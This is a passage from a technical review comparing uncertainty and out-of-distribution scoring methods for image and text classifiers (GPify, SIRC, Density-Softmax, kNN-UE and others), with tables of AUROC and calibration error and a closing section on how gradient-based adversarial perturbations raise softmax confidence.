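| ResNet34 | correct ID / OOD | 86.53 | 86.99 | 87.47 | 89.11 | 94.39 | 94.54 |
| ResNet34 | all ID / OOD | 79.89 | 82.65 | 81.04 | 83.90 | 93.66 | 93.87 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | correct ID / wrong ID | 87.58 | 82.15 | 87.83 | 84.79 | 87.71 | 87.80 |
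| EfficientNet-B0 | correct ID / OOD | 83.82 | 82.21 | 83.67 | 83.24 | 83.78 | 83.80 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | all ID / OOD | 75.87 | 75.83 | 75.53 | 76.25 | 75.80 | 75.78 |
| ViT-B16 | correct ID / wrong ID | 83.27 | 85.90 | 84.41 | 87.08 | 86.16 | 86.16 |
| ViT-B16 | correct ID / OOD | 80.76 | 85.43 | 82.32 | 86.35 | 84.85 | 84.85 |
| ViT-B16 | all ID / OOD | 72.53 | 76.41 | 73.76 | 78.63 | 75.90 | 75.90 |
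| Swin-B | correct ID / wrong ID | 90.90 | 86.42 | 91.27 | 88.10 | 88.47 | 90.52 |
| Swin-B | correct ID / OOD | 86.96 | 86.05 | 87.94 | 87.10 | 87.85 | 88.34 |
| Swin-B | all ID / OOD | 81.82 | 81.53 | 82.72 | 82.54 | 84.63 | 83.26 |

Tuned GPify beats SIRC in ten of the twelve rows, but in five of those its lead is under 0.6 points. Kristoffersson Lind and colleagues count eight wins because they compare GPify with every version of SIRC, including those that don't use a flow.

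The experiments use one split of the classes and give one result per classifier, without error bars. With 1,000 ID and 2,500 OOD images, an AUROC near 83% has a sampling error of about 0.8 points, by a standard approximation. The error on the difference between two scores is probably smaller, since both rank the same images, but a lead of a few tenths of a point is still weak evidence. A different class split or training run could change the results further.

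With training-data percentiles, GPify is about 3 points worse than the MSP at separating correct from wrong predictions on every classifier except ViT-B16. Xia and Bouganis had predicted that products would have this weakness. Tuning s helps because s is tuned to improve this separation. For Swin-B, the large tuned value of 2.33 weakens the flow's influence. Compared with s = 1, GPify gains 2 points at separating correct from wrong predictions and loses 1.4 at separating all ID inputs from OOD inputs.

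ViT-B16 differs because its flow outperforms its MSP on all three comparisons, even at detecting wrong predictions on ID images. SIRC is designed on the assumption that the second score doesn't help with that task, so it limits that score's influence and gains only part of the flow's advantage. GPify gives the flow more influence, which helps here, but the tuned version is still slightly worse than the flow alone at detecting OOD images.

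On EfficientNet-B0, sampled GPify stays within about 0.2 points of the MSP in every comparison. One possible reason is that nearly all test images, both ID and OOD, get percentiles close to 1, which would make the GPify score almost equal to the MSP.

### The ResNet34 result

For ResNet34, the AUROC for all ID against OOD is 82.65% with the flow alone, 83.90% with training-data percentiles and 93.66% with sampled ones. The last two setups differ only in the reference set.

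Percentiles from either reference set put images in the same order, except that some images may tie. Rescaling a score without changing the order usually has little effect on selective classification. Rabanser and Papernot (2025) argue in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* that a calibration correction that preserves order rarely changes which predictions a system accepts. GPify is an exception because it multiplies the rescaled score by another one, and the order of the products depends on the spacing of the percentiles. This makes a jump possible in principle but leaves open whether one of nearly 10 points is plausible.

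A rough ceiling comes from assuming that the MSP and the flow's score, suitably transformed, follow normal distributions with the same spread for ID and OOD images, and that they are independent within each group. If the two AUROCs are Φ(z1) and Φ(z2), where Φ is the cumulative normal curve, the best possible combination has an AUROC of

Φ(√(z1² + z2²))

The MSP's 79.89% corresponds to z = 0.84 and the flow's 82.65% to z = 0.94. If the two scores were independent and normal, combining them would give at most z = 1.26, or 89.6%. GPify's 93.66% is well above this, even though its two scores come from the same feature vector and are unlikely to be independent. Real scores need not be normal, so 89.6% isn't a strict limit, but exceeding it by this much would need an unusually favourable pattern in the scores.

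Saturation is one possible explanation. Nearly all points drawn from a Gaussian in 512 dimensions lie at about the same distance from the origin, so the sampled reference likelihoods may fall in a narrow band. If the likelihoods of real images vary more, most images will fall below or above the whole band and get percentiles of 0 or 1. GPify then gives images below the band the minimum score of 0.01 and leaves the MSP of those above it unchanged.

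A switch that passed 90% of ID images and blocked 90% of OOD images would reach an AUROC of about 93% if the MSP correctly ranked 80% of the pairs in which both images passed. But the same flow, used alone, would rank 81% of all pairs correctly. Even if it ranked pairs on the same side of the band at random, its AUROC would be about 90%, above the 82.65% in the table. So saturation alone doesn't easily explain these numbers.

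Ties could account for the difference. Every image with a percentile of 0 gets the same GPify score. A correct AUROC counts a tied pair as half a success, but a program that only sorts the scores may break ties by the order of the files. If ID images came first, every tied pair would count as a full success. With a quarter of ID images and 80% of OOD images tied at the bottom, that would add 10 points to the AUROC, about the size of the jump. Ties could also have lowered the other figure. If the flow overfitted its training data, many ordinary test images would rank below all the training images, and GPify would be unable to tell them from OOD images.

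Both causes are possible, but neither is established. Kristoffersson Lind and colleagues don't discuss the jump, report the number of ties, or say how they handled them.

Two baselines also give odd results on ResNet34. The distance to the tenth-nearest training feature gets 21% to 25% on the three comparisons, and GradNorm, which mixes softmax information with the length of the feature vector, gets 25% to 29%. Results this far below 50% mean that both scores carry information, but with the sign reversed. A single sign error in the code can't fully explain this, because both scores exceed 60% on each of the other classifiers. Either ResNet34's features are unusual or something went wrong in that run, so the ResNet34 rows deserve little weight until somebody repeats the experiment.

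### Combining scores without a flow

#### SIRC

Xia and Bouganis tested SIRC more thoroughly than anyone has tested GPify. They trained three convolutional architectures on 200 ImageNet classes, five times each, and averaged the results over nine OOD sets. They did not use a flow. For a ResNet-50, the MSP separated correct ID predictions from OOD images with an AUROC of 91.0%. SIRC reached 92.6% by combining the MSP with the residual score, which measures how far a feature vector lies outside the usual ID directions. Adding the residual score lowered the AUROC for separating correct from wrong predictions by less than 0.2 points.

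Most of that gain comes from a single OOD set of random noise, on which the AUROC rose from 89.3% to 98.2%. Without that set, the average gain falls from 1.6 points to 0.6. SIRC gained 3 points on close-ups of textures. Its AUROC went from 85.6% to 85.5% on ImageNet classes chosen for their similarity to the ID classes, the set that most closely resembles GPify's test.

SIRC's limit on the second score's influence also helped when that score was poor. On video frames from colonoscopies, the residual score did worse than guessing, with an AUROC of 38%, yet SIRC lost only 0.2 points. The energy score, which lacks this safeguard, beat the MSP on average at detecting OOD images but was worse at separating correct from wrong ID predictions, with an AUROC of 82% against 90%. Xia and Bouganis also varied the share of OOD inputs and the relative penalties for mistakes. When wrong ID predictions dominated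 the risk, no score beat the plain MSP.

#### A sum in place of SIRC

Narasimhan and colleagues combined the same kinds of scores, again without a flow, in the weighted sum derived from theory. They call this a plug-in rule because it replaces the true error probability and density ratio with available scores. With a pretrained ResNet-101 on ImageNet, they measured the area under the risk-coverage curve, where lower is better. Half the test images were OOD, and accepting one carried three times the penalty of a wrong prediction on an ID image. In the table, SIRC and the plug-in rule both combine the MSP with the residual score.

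| OOD images | MSP | SIRC | Plug-in sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 0.227 | 0.211 | 0.191 |
| LSUN | 0.234 | 0.198 | 0.170 |
| CelebA | 0.241 | 0.178 | 0.145 |
| Colorectal | 0.218 | 0.161 | 0.149 |
| iNaturalist | 0.195 | 0.175 | 0.162 |
| Texture | 0.220 | 0.219 | 0.252 |
| OpenImages-O | 0.203 | 0.201 | 0.215 |
| ImageNet-O | 0.325 | 0.327 | 0.378 |

The plug-in rule wins on the first five sets and loses on the last three, where it is also worse than the MSP. Its worst result is on ImageNet-O, whose images were chosen to fool a trained ResNet, so a score from another ResNet's features may well fail there. Narasimhan and colleagues attribute the losses to the second scores, which detect these OOD images poorly. A sum carries that weakness into the final ranking, while SIRC mostly falls back on the MSP. When they replaced the residual score with the sum of absolute feature values, the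 plug-in rule did worse than the MSP on all eight sets.

The theoretically optimal form therefore helps only if the numbers going into it are good enough. Information about the OOD images in the test can matter more than the form or the quality of those numbers. In another experiment with CIFAR-100 as the ID data, the researchers also trained on an unlabelled mixture containing 10% OOD images of the same kind as those in the test. This version had the lowest area on five of seven OOD sets. On Texture it reached 0.218, compared with 0.318 for the better plug-in rule trained on ID data alone and 0.402 for the MSP.

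#### How to choose the weight

Adding two scores also requires a weight, and Franc and colleagues chose theirs in a way that favours the combination. They added the MSP to either the distance to the nearest training features or ViM, which combines the energy score with the residual score. Neither of these OOD scores uses a flow. For each performance measure, they then chose the weight and threshold that did best on the labelled evaluation images, including the OOD images. Because they could choose a weight that ignored the OOD score or one that ignored the MSP, the combination could not do worse than either score alone.

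With CIFAR-10 as the ID data and CIFAR-100 as the OOD data, the system had to accept at least 80% of ID images and at most 21% of OOD images. The error rate on accepted ID images was 0.676% with the MSP, 0.665% with the nearest-neighbour distance and 0.652% with the two combined. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, so the difference between the last two rates is about one image. Adding ViM to the MSP left the error rate at 0.676%.

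More usefully, a weighted sum of the nearest-neighbour distance and the MSP did well on every measure. The distance was the best single score for telling ID from OOD images, with an AUROC of 89.6% against 87.1% for the MSP, while the MSP was best at ranking errors. The sum could match both, though with a different weight for each measure.

Yang and colleagues' CORE doesn't use a flow, but it combines scores without a tuned weight by standardizing them and adding them. They tested it on five classifiers, with 40 pairs of ID and OOD datasets in all. CORE ranked first for three of the classifiers and averaged 84.9% AUROC, compared with 80.6% for the energy score, which is one of its ingredients, and 83.6% for a Mahalanobis score on normalized features.

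This is a larger gain than most in this section, but it is only for OOD detection. Yang and colleagues did not test whether CORE ranks correct predictions above wrong ones. The energy score did this poorly in Xia and Bouganis's experiments, so CORE may be a worse choice than the MSP for a system that must reject both OOD inputs and misclassified ones.

#### Familiar classes in a new form

Heng and Soh tested selective classification under covariate shift. Their image test sets mix ordinary ImageNet photographs with variants such as sketches, artistic renditions and corrupted images. Their classifiers included CLIP, which matches images with written labels, and EVA, an image classifier trained on labelled ImageNet data. For text, they used Amazon product reviews. The table shows the error rate for each score, in percent, averaged over all levels of coverage. None of these scores uses a flow.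 RLog is the gap between the two largest logits, and Δ-KNN compares an input's distances to training examples the classifier got right with its distances to those it got wrong.

| Score | CLIP | EVA | Amazon reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 8.43 | 5.43 | 13.9 |
| SIRC | 14.8 | 5.87 | 14.0 |
| RLog | 5.67 | 4.11 | 14.1 |
| Δ-KNN | 5.89 | 4.31 | 14.2 |
| Δ-KNN + RLog | 5.01 | 4.00 | 13.8 |

SIRC does worse than the MSP on all three, and far worse on CLIP, so it is only partly protected against a bad second score. Heng and Soh say that methods that treat ID and OOD inputs separately need to be adapted for covariate shift.

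Most of the improvement on CLIP comes from replacing the MSP with RLog, which lowers the average error by 2.8 points. Adding Δ-KNN to RLog lowers it by another 0.7. Unlike the MSP, RLog ranks inputs in the same order when all logits are divided by a constant, so it is less sensitive to badly scaled logits. On the reviews, RLog is slightly worse than the MSP, and the best score is the sum of the MSP and a Mahalanobis version of Δ-KNN, at 13.6%.

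No one has tested GPify this way. A flow fitted to photographs would probably give sketches low percentiles, so GPify would reject many sketches that the classifier had recognized.

### Two thresholds instead of one score

Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, question whether the two scores should be combined into one number. They set separate thresholds for an OOD score and an ID confidence score, and accept a prediction only if it passes both. None of the scores in their study comes from a normalizing flow.

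Their first measure, DS-F1 ("DS" for double scoring), uses two quantities. Precision is the share of accepted inputs that are correct ID predictions. Recall is the number of accepted correct predictions divided by the number of ID inputs, so a wrong prediction on an ID input counts against it whether or not the system accepts it. F1 is their harmonic mean, which simplifies to

F1 = 2 · (correct predictions accepted) / (inputs accepted + ID inputs)

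DS-F1 is the highest F1 that any pair of thresholds achieves.

Of the eight example predictions in the background section, six are for ID inputs, and four of those are correct. The best single threshold accepts scores of 0.60 or more. It accepts six inputs, four of them classified correctly, for an F1 of 8/12, or 0.67. If a second score is low for C, the confidently classified penguin, a second threshold can remove C without losing D and F, whose first scores are lower than C's. F1 then rises to 8/11, or 0.73.

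The second measure, DS-AURC, is the area under a risk-coverage curve. Coverage here is the share of ID inputs accepted, and risk is the share of accepted inputs that are OOD or wrongly classified. Many pairs of thresholds can give the same coverage, so the curve uses the pair with the lowest risk at each coverage level.

On both measures, two scores always do at least as well as one, because setting a score's threshold low enough removes its effect. Li and colleagues prove this and present it as a guarantee. But the thresholds are chosen using the test labels, so even a useless second score could appear to help by luck. An improvement is therefore weak evidence that the second score is useful, and only the size of the gain is informative.

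The experiments tested a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 and a transformer on ImageNet, pairing the maximum softmax probability (MSP) with 18 other scores. Out-of-distribution images are called "near" if they resemble the in-distribution data and "far" if they don't. The table gives F1 as a percentage and the area as an average risk. Its "best pair" is the pairing that did best in each column, chosen after the results were known.

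| ID data | OOD data | F1, MSP alone | F1, best pair | Risk, MSP alone | Risk, best pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | near | 67.42 | 67.67 | 20.3% | 19.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | far | 57.03 | 59.16 | 36.8% | 31.3% |
| ImageNet | near | 70.55 | 70.70 | 24.1% | 22.6% |
| ImageNet | far | 79.05 | 79.60 | 9.8% | 7.7% |

Even with these advantages, the second score adds almost nothing to F1 on near OOD images. It lowers the average risk somewhat, mostly on far OOD images. When SIRC and the plug-in rule were used as single scores, most versions had slightly lower average risk than the MSP on CIFAR-100, but all of them had higher average risk on ImageNet.

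A score that performs poorly alone can still be useful in combination. On far OOD images for CIFAR-100, the Gram score alone had an average risk of 54.9%, much worse than the MSP's 36.8%, yet Gram and the MSP made the best pair. Gram apparently ranks most inputs badly but can detect some OOD images that the MSP misses. The same could be true of a flow, so a modest AUROC for the flow alone doesn't show whether adding it would help.

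One smaller experiment by Li and colleagues is fairer because they fixed the thresholds in advance. They chose the thresholds on CIFAR-100 with CIFAR-10 as the OOD data, then applied them to CIFAR-100 with MNIST's handwritten digits as the OOD data instead. The second score is ReAct, which limits unusually large feature values before computing the logits.

| Scores | F1 with thresholds chosen in advance | F1 with the best thresholds for the test |
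|---|---|---|
| MSP | 24.4 | 27.2 |
| ReAct | 24.9 | 30.3 |
| Both | 26.0 | 31.9 |

The pair still leads ReAct, now by 1.1 points, but it loses 5.9 points because its thresholds have to be chosen on different OOD images. In this test, setting the thresholds well matters more than adding a score. A single combined score like GPify would have the same problem, since it also needs a threshold.

A single number can in principle reject both kinds of mistake, although Li and colleagues argue that it hardly can. When the error probability and the density ratio are known, the optimal rule thresholds one number. That rule lets a very low density ratio make up for slightly lower confidence, which a pair of thresholds can't do. Two thresholds may still be safer when the scores only roughly approximate those quantities.

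#### Training a better classifier

The same study compares adding a score with improving the classifier. Its training recipe, SURE+, combines stronger image augmentation, an optimizer designed to find stable solutions, and averaging of the network's weights over time. On CIFAR-100, it raised the F1 of the MSP alone from 67.4 to 70.7 for near OOD images and from 57.0 to 61.4 for far ones. Both increases are larger than those from the best pairing with the original classifier.

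Part of this comes from accuracy, which rose from 77.3% to 81.7% and directly affects F1. According to Rabanser and Papernot, a classifier whose probabilities are closer to the truth makes fewer mistakes, and its MSP also tends to rank the remaining mistakes better. Adding a second score can still help after the classifier improves. With a larger network on ImageNet, SURE+ raised the MSP's F1 for near OOD images from 75.4 to 77.1, and pairing the MSP with ReAct raised F1 to 78.0.

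### How much the combination, the flow and the formula contribute

GPify's results can be roughly broken down because Kristoffersson Lind and colleagues also tested SIRC with three second scores that don't come from a flow: the sum of absolute feature values, the residual score and the nearest-neighbour distance. The table uses the AUROC for separating correct ID predictions from OOD images. Its first column of differences shows the gain from adding the flow to the MSP through SIRC. The next compares that version of SIRC with the best of the three flow-free versions, and the last compares tuned GPify with SIRC using the same ingredients.

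| Classifier | Adding a second score | Flow instead of a simpler score | GPify instead of SIRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet34 | +0.94 | +0.28 | +7.07 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | −0.15 | −0.63 | +0.13 |
| ViT-B16 | +1.56 | +0.77 | +2.53 |
| Swin-B | +0.98 | +0.21 | +0.40 |

Adding a second score improves results by about one point on three classifiers but gives no improvement on EfficientNet-B0. This agrees with the studies that didn't use flows, which found little benefit when OOD images resemble the ID data and more when they look very different.

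The density estimate adds less than one percentage point in every setting. The comparison is slightly unfair to the flow because it is measured against the best of three alternatives, but simpler scores also do well on their own. On ViT-B16, where the flow helps most, it reaches 85.43% alone. The residual score reaches 85.38% and ViM reaches 85.65%, and neither requires training a flow or setting aside 4,000 images for it.

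The choice of formula has the largest effect, but not a consistent one. Leaving aside ResNet34, GPify's only clear lead over SIRC is on ViT-B16, where the second score was better than the MSP and deserved more weight. On Swin-B, GPify is 0.75 points worse than SIRC at separating correct from wrong predictions. The plug-in sum of Narasimhan and colleagues shows the same pattern on a larger scale. A formula that gives more weight to the second score than SIRC does will beat SIRC when that score is good and do worse when it is poor. ID data can show how well each score detects wrong predictions, as they would have for ViT-B16, but not how well it will detect unseen OOD images.

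## Experiments on calibration when inputs change

The AUROCs in the previous section measure ranking, not calibration. Suppose a classifier makes 100 predictions with confidence 0.9, of which 90 are right, and another 100 with confidence 0.6, of which 60 are right. Its expected calibration error (ECE) is zero, but its AUROC for separating right from wrong predictions is 70%, counting ties as half.

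Halving every confidence, to 0.45 and 0.30, preserves their order, so the AUROC stays at 70%, but it raises the ECE to 0.375. This doesn't matter if the goal is only to reject the least confident half. But Chow's rule with a rejection cost of 0.3, which accepts anything above 0.7, would now reject all 200 predictions. Conversely, giving all 200 predictions the overall accuracy of 0.75 as their confidence brings the ECE back to zero but lowers the AUROC to 50%.

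Real models show the same split. Bui and Liu trained a Posterior Network on CIFAR-100 as a baseline. It was slightly better than a plain network at detecting CIFAR-10 images as OOD, with an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.760 against 0.745, but its ECE on ordinary test images was 0.391 against 0.086. A bin's confidence can exceed its accuracy by at most the bin's error rate, so over-confidence can add no more to the ECE than the network's overall error rate, which was 0.227. Under-confidence therefore accounts for at least 0.164. GPify averages a class probability with 1/C in the same way, so in theory it should also be under-confident on ordinary inputs.

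### Density-Softmax on corrupted images

Density-Softmax multiplies a classifier's logits by a scaled flow density. Bui and Liu tested it mainly under covariate shift, where a prediction can still be right. Their main test sets, CIFAR-10-C, CIFAR-100-C and ImageNet-C, consist of ordinary test images with blur, noise and other corruptions added at five levels of severity. They used a Wide ResNet as the classifier for the two CIFAR sets and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet.

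The table compares Density-Softmax with a plain network, an ensemble that averages the predictions of four networks, and SNGP, whose last layer is an approximate Gaussian process. Negative log-likelihood (NLL) is the average of −log p, where p is the probability given to the true class. It penalizes confident mistakes heavily, since −log p is 0.69 when p is 0.5 and 4.6 when p is 0.01.

| Test images | Measure | Plain network | Ensemble | SNGP | Density-Softmax |
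|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | accuracy | 76.1% | 77.9% | 78.5% | 79.2% |
| CIFAR-10-C | NLL | 1.05 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| CIFAR-10-C | ECE | 0.153 | 0.087 | 0.078 | 0.060 |
| CIFAR-100-C | accuracy | 51.4% | 54.1% | 54.6% | 54.7% |
| CIFAR-100-C | NLL | 2.70 | 2.27 | 2.02 | 1.96 |
| CIFAR-100-C | ECE | 0.239 | 0.138 | 0.092 | 0.089 |
| ImageNet-C | accuracy | 40.5% | 44.9% | 41.1% | 44.6% |
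| ImageNet-C | NLL | 3.21 | 2.82 | 3.03 | 2.81 |
| ImageNet-C | ECE | 0.103 | 0.047 | 0.045 | 0.042 |

Density-Softmax had the lowest ECE on all three sets, though it beat SNGP by only 0.003 on the last two. It also did best on CIFAR-10.1, a newly collected test set with the same ten classes, with an ECE of 0.016, compared with 0.025 for the ensemble and 0.064 for the plain network. It had no such lead on uncorrupted images. Its ECE on ordinary CIFAR-100 images was 0.038, compared with about 0.020 for the ensemble and SNGP.

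The stronger argument for Density-Softmax is its efficiency. On CIFAR-10 it has 36.58 million parameters, compared with 36.50 million for the plain network and 146 million for the ensemble. It takes 0.5% longer than the plain network to make a prediction, while the ensemble takes almost three times as long. Training it is slower than training a plain network but takes less compute than training the ensemble.

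#### Which part of the method helps

Density-Softmax adds a normalizing flow, a gradient penalty with weight λ, and a retrained last layer to a plain network. An ablation on CIFAR-10 partly separates their effects.

| Version | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, corrupted | ECE, clean | ECE, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 96.0% | 76.1% | 0.023 | 0.153 |
| Flow and retraining, no penalty | 96.1% | 77.0% | 0.015 | 0.086 |
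| All three, λ = 0.0001 | 96.0% | 79.2% | 0.010 | 0.060 |
| All three, λ = 1 | 95.0% | 80.0% | 0.015 | 0.039 |
| Flow and penalty (λ = 1), no retraining | 94.8% | 79.9% | 0.017 | 0.041 |

With the default λ of 0.0001, the ECE on corrupted images falls by 0.093, and 0.067 of that drop occurs without any gradient penalty. Retraining the last layer makes little difference at λ = 1, so the flow probably accounts for most of the 0.067. The penalty explains most of the gain in accuracy. Bui and Liu illustrate this with the most severe defocus blur, where the penalty raises accuracy from 78.6% to 91.2%, but the average gain over all corruptions is only 2.2 points.

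An appendix gives the plain network's ECE on corrupted images as 0.053, which would make it better calibrated than Density-Softmax. This is almost certainly a misprint for 0.153, the value in two other tables. A baseline whose density model has no effect on its softmax also has an ECE of 0.153.

Two comparisons are missing. The ablation doesn't test the penalty without the flow on corrupted images. On clean images, removing the flow raised the ECE from 0.01 to 0.03. Bui and Liu also didn't test a plain network with temperature scaling, because they excluded methods that need extra calibration data. A plain network is badly over-confident on corrupted images, so dividing all its logits by one suitable constant would also lower its ECE. The flow's likelihoods fall as the corruption gets worse, which suggests that the density adds something a constant could not, but the experiments don't measure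 how much.

### An independent test on text

Hashimoto, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2024), in *Efficient Nearest Neighbor based Uncertainty Estimation for Natural Language Processing Tasks*, used Density-Softmax as a baseline and found much less benefit. They fine-tuned DeBERTa language models on three tasks and tested each on data like the training data and on data from another source. One model learned to classify film reviews as positive or negative and was also tested on restaurant reviews. Another learned to classify the logical relation between two sentences on the MNLI dataset and was also tested on SNLI. The third learned to find names in broadcast news and was also tested on newswire articles and telephone conversations. The classes stay the same in each task, so this is again covariate shift.

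Two of the other methods also use closeness to the training data, but without a flow. *Beyond In-Domain Scenarios* (Tomani, Waseda and colleagues, 2023) introduces Density-Aware Calibration (DAC), which gives each input its own temperature, computed from its distances to the nearest training examples at every layer of the network. Hashimoto and colleagues' own method, kNN-UE, scales the logits by how close the 32 nearest training examples are and how many of them have the predicted label. The table shows ECE in percent.

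| Test data | Plain softmax | Temperature scaling | Density-Softmax | DAC | kNN-UE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (ID) | 4.42 | 4.10 | 4.23 | 1.51 | 0.95 |
| Restaurant reviews | 4.69 | 5.10 | 4.99 | 2.35 | 1.45 |
| MNLI (ID) | 8.36 | 2.73 | 8.42 | 1.42 | 1.41 |
| SNLI | 9.77 | 3.92 | 10.09 | 2.27 | 1.80 |
| Broadcast news (ID) | 7.79 | 5.34 | 7.32 | 1.62 | 1.78 |
| Newswire | 17.05 | 12.76 | 16.10 | 7.91 | 7.50 |
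| Telephone | 21.20 | 19.69 | 24.40 | 14.42 | 14.15 |

Density-Softmax stays within one point of the plain softmax on six of the seven test sets and is 3.2 points worse on the seventh. It is also worse at using confidence to tell film reviews from restaurant reviews, with an AUROC of 59%, against 63% for the plain softmax.

One likely reason is that the methods set their parameters on different data. Temperature scaling, DAC and kNN-UE use held-out validation data, where the model's over-confidence is visible. Density-Softmax retrains its last layer on the training data, which the model has already fitted, so nothing prevents the new weights from restoring the confidence that the density removed. Held-out data can't be the whole explanation, since temperature scaling also uses it but barely helps on the reviews. The kind of data may also matter, since SNGP did well on corrupted images but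 was worse than the plain softmax on both MNLI and SNLI.

The MNLI results also show that calibration can vary widely with almost no difference in ranking. DAC cut the ECE from 8.36 to 1.42, but its AUROC for separating right from wrong predictions was 96.9%, against 97.0% for the plain softmax. A Posterior Network also had an AUROC of 97.0%, despite an ECE of 33.83.

One advantage of Density-Softmax is its speed. It took 8.6 seconds on the MNLI test set, compared with 8.4 for the plain softmax and 785 for DAC. But kNN-UE, which is well calibrated, took only 9.1 seconds.

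### A density-dependent temperature for object detection

The 2026 benchmark *VOLTA* tests ten uncertainty methods, on corrupted CIFAR-10 images among other data. It discusses Density-Softmax but leaves it out of the comparison. The closest recent relative is a method for self-driving cars. Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026), in *Query2Uncertainty*, fit a RealNVP flow for each class to the feature vectors of correctly detected objects, such as cars and pedestrians. They then divide the logits by

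T · [1 + γ · tanh(s · z)]

where z is the object's log-density in standard deviations from its average on a calibration set, after they have clipped extreme values. T is an ordinary temperature, s sets how strongly density counts, and γ limits its effect.

This avoids a weakness of Density-Softmax, where an ordinary input's density can be a tiny fraction of the highest density in training, but it also limits how far a low density can reduce the confidence. With T = 1.5 and γ = 0.4, the temperature stays between 0.9 and 2.1, so a detection with a logit of 4 gets a confidence between 0.87 and 0.99 however strange the object looks. That seems right for a car in heavy snow but wrong for an object of a class that the detector has never seen.

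Beemelmanns and colleagues report better calibration than standard methods for a camera-based detector and a laser-based one, on both ordinary and shifted data. Their method uses held-out data to set how much weight to give the density, as the better methods on text do.

### Does calibration error make sense for OOD inputs?

The calibration error in that study counts a detection that matches no real object as wrong, whatever its confidence. Kristoffersson Lind and colleagues reject this approach for OOD inputs because any confidence above zero on such an input adds to the ECE. They report only AUROCs for GPify.

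But the ECE is still defined if every OOD prediction counts as wrong. On a test with only OOD inputs, it then equals the average confidence, and its ideal value is zero. If the average confidence on a set of penguins is 0.60 with softmax and 0.05 with GPify, those are also their ECEs, and GPify scores better because it has low confidence on OOD inputs, as intended.

Other researchers have measured calibration this way for years. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018) extends calibration error to test sets that include OOD inputs, because these inputs belong to no class and should get low confidence. *Towards Maximizing the Representation Gap between In-Domain & Out-of-Distribution Examples* (2020) uses equal numbers of ID and OOD inputs. Bui and Liu compute ECE on misclassified images alone, where accuracy is also zero by definition.

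Confidence above zero can reduce the error, so the claim that it always adds to it isn't quite true either. Suppose 100 ID predictions have a confidence of 0.80 and 95 of them are right, so the gap is 0.15. If we add 19 penguins, also with a confidence of 0.80 and all counted as wrong, then 95 of 119 predictions are right, or 79.8%. The gap falls to about 0.002 because overconfidence on the penguins cancels the under-confidence on ID inputs.

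This is a better objection to ECE on mixed data than the one in the GPify paper. If GPify is as under-confident on ID inputs as theory suggests, adding OOD inputs could make it look better calibrated than it is. *Calibrated Language Model Fine-Tuning for In- and Out-of-Distribution Data* (2020) avoids the problem by defining calibration separately for each kind of data. Confidence should match accuracy on ID data, and uncertainty should be high on OOD data. But "high" is vague, and a user still doesn't know how often a prediction with a score of 0.3 is right.

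Some papers use ranking measures instead. Tomani and colleagues conclude from improvements in AUROC and similar measures that DAC gives more robust calibration on OOD data. The improvements show better separation of ID from OOD inputs, but these measures don't measure calibration, since halving every confidence would leave them all unchanged.

The objection to measuring ECE on OOD inputs doesn't apply to the 1,000 ID images in Kristoffersson Lind and colleagues' final test.

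### A test of GPify's numbers

Those 1,000 images would be enough for a first check, with no new training. One would group them into bins by GPify score and compare each bin's average score with its accuracy. In the theory section's example, a model that is right 90% of the time would have an average score of about 0.46. With 1,000 images, the sampling error on 90% accuracy is about one percentage point, so a gap that large would be easy to detect.

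A fuller test would add OOD images in proportions fixed in advance, such as 1%, 10% and 50%, and count every prediction on them as wrong. It should report the ID and OOD results separately to reveal any cancellation. It should also include a measure on which a constant score can't do best, such as the average squared difference between the score and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). In the example with 200 predictions, this average is 0.165 for the original scores, 0.188 for the constant 0.75 and 0.311 for the halved scores. The obvious baselines are the plain MSP and the MSP after temperature scaling.

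GPify's scores could be read as probabilities for a given share of OOD inputs if about 80% of the predictions scored near 0.8 were right, and likewise at other scores. A scoring method that meets this condition at one share will usually fail it at another.

If the raw scores don't match accuracy, it may still be possible to convert them into scores that do. One could fit an increasing curve from score to accuracy on one mixture, then apply it to a mixture with the same share of OOD images but different OOD classes. If the converted scores matched accuracy on the second mixture, GPify would need only this conversion to be usable. If they matched only for the OOD classes used to fit the curve, an operator could not trust the converted score on a new kind of input.

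## Experiments with adversarial inputs

The tests so far did not use adversarial inputs, which are inputs that somebody has altered slightly to make the classifier err. For example, a person still sees a spitz in an altered photograph, but the classifier outputs "arctic fox" with near certainty. GPify detects many such images on some networks, but on one network it gives them higher confidence than almost every unaltered photograph.

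### How an attack raises the MSP

Training changes a network's weights to lower its loss. An attack leaves the weights alone and changes the pixels to raise the loss. The basic iterative method, which Kristoffersson Lind and colleagues used, repeats one step:

new image = old image + α · sign(gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels)

Every pixel value changes by the same small amount α, in whichever direction increases the loss. These changes add up because there are so many pixels. Suppose the lead of "spitz" over "fox" is a weighted sum of the 150,528 values in a photograph, with weights of average size 0.01. Changing each value by 0.002, about half of one brightness step out of 255, can change the lead by about 3 (150,528 × 0.01 × 0.002), enough to turn a lead of 2 into a deficit of 1.

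If the attack continues after the classifier's answer has changed, it mostly raises the probability of the wrong class, which is now the MSP, so a high MSP does not indicate that an input is safe. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, measured this effect on 14 networks trained on CIFAR-10. They used projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes similar steps but limits how far any pixel value can move in total. The table gives AUROCs for separating clean images from attacked ones.

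| Score | Limit 2/255 | Limit 4/255 | Limit 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 37.0% | 10.5% | 2.3% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 72.3% | 80.0% | 87.5% |
| Movement of the feature vector | 91.4% | 93.6% | 88.8% |

The Mahalanobis score amounts to a simple Gaussian density model of the feature vectors, and it improves as the attack gets stronger. The last score measures how far a slight rotation, blur or compression of the image moves the feature vector. It uses no density and does best at every limit.

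A density can help detect an attack only if the attack moves the features away from the training data, as the background section's one-dimensional example shows. Spitzes cluster at +1 and foxes at −1. An attack that pushes a spitz's feature to −5 gets an MSP of almost 1, but no training image lies there, so a good flow should give it a low density. An attack that stops at −1 gets an MSP of 0.88 and lands among the foxes, where the density is high.

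### GPify's test

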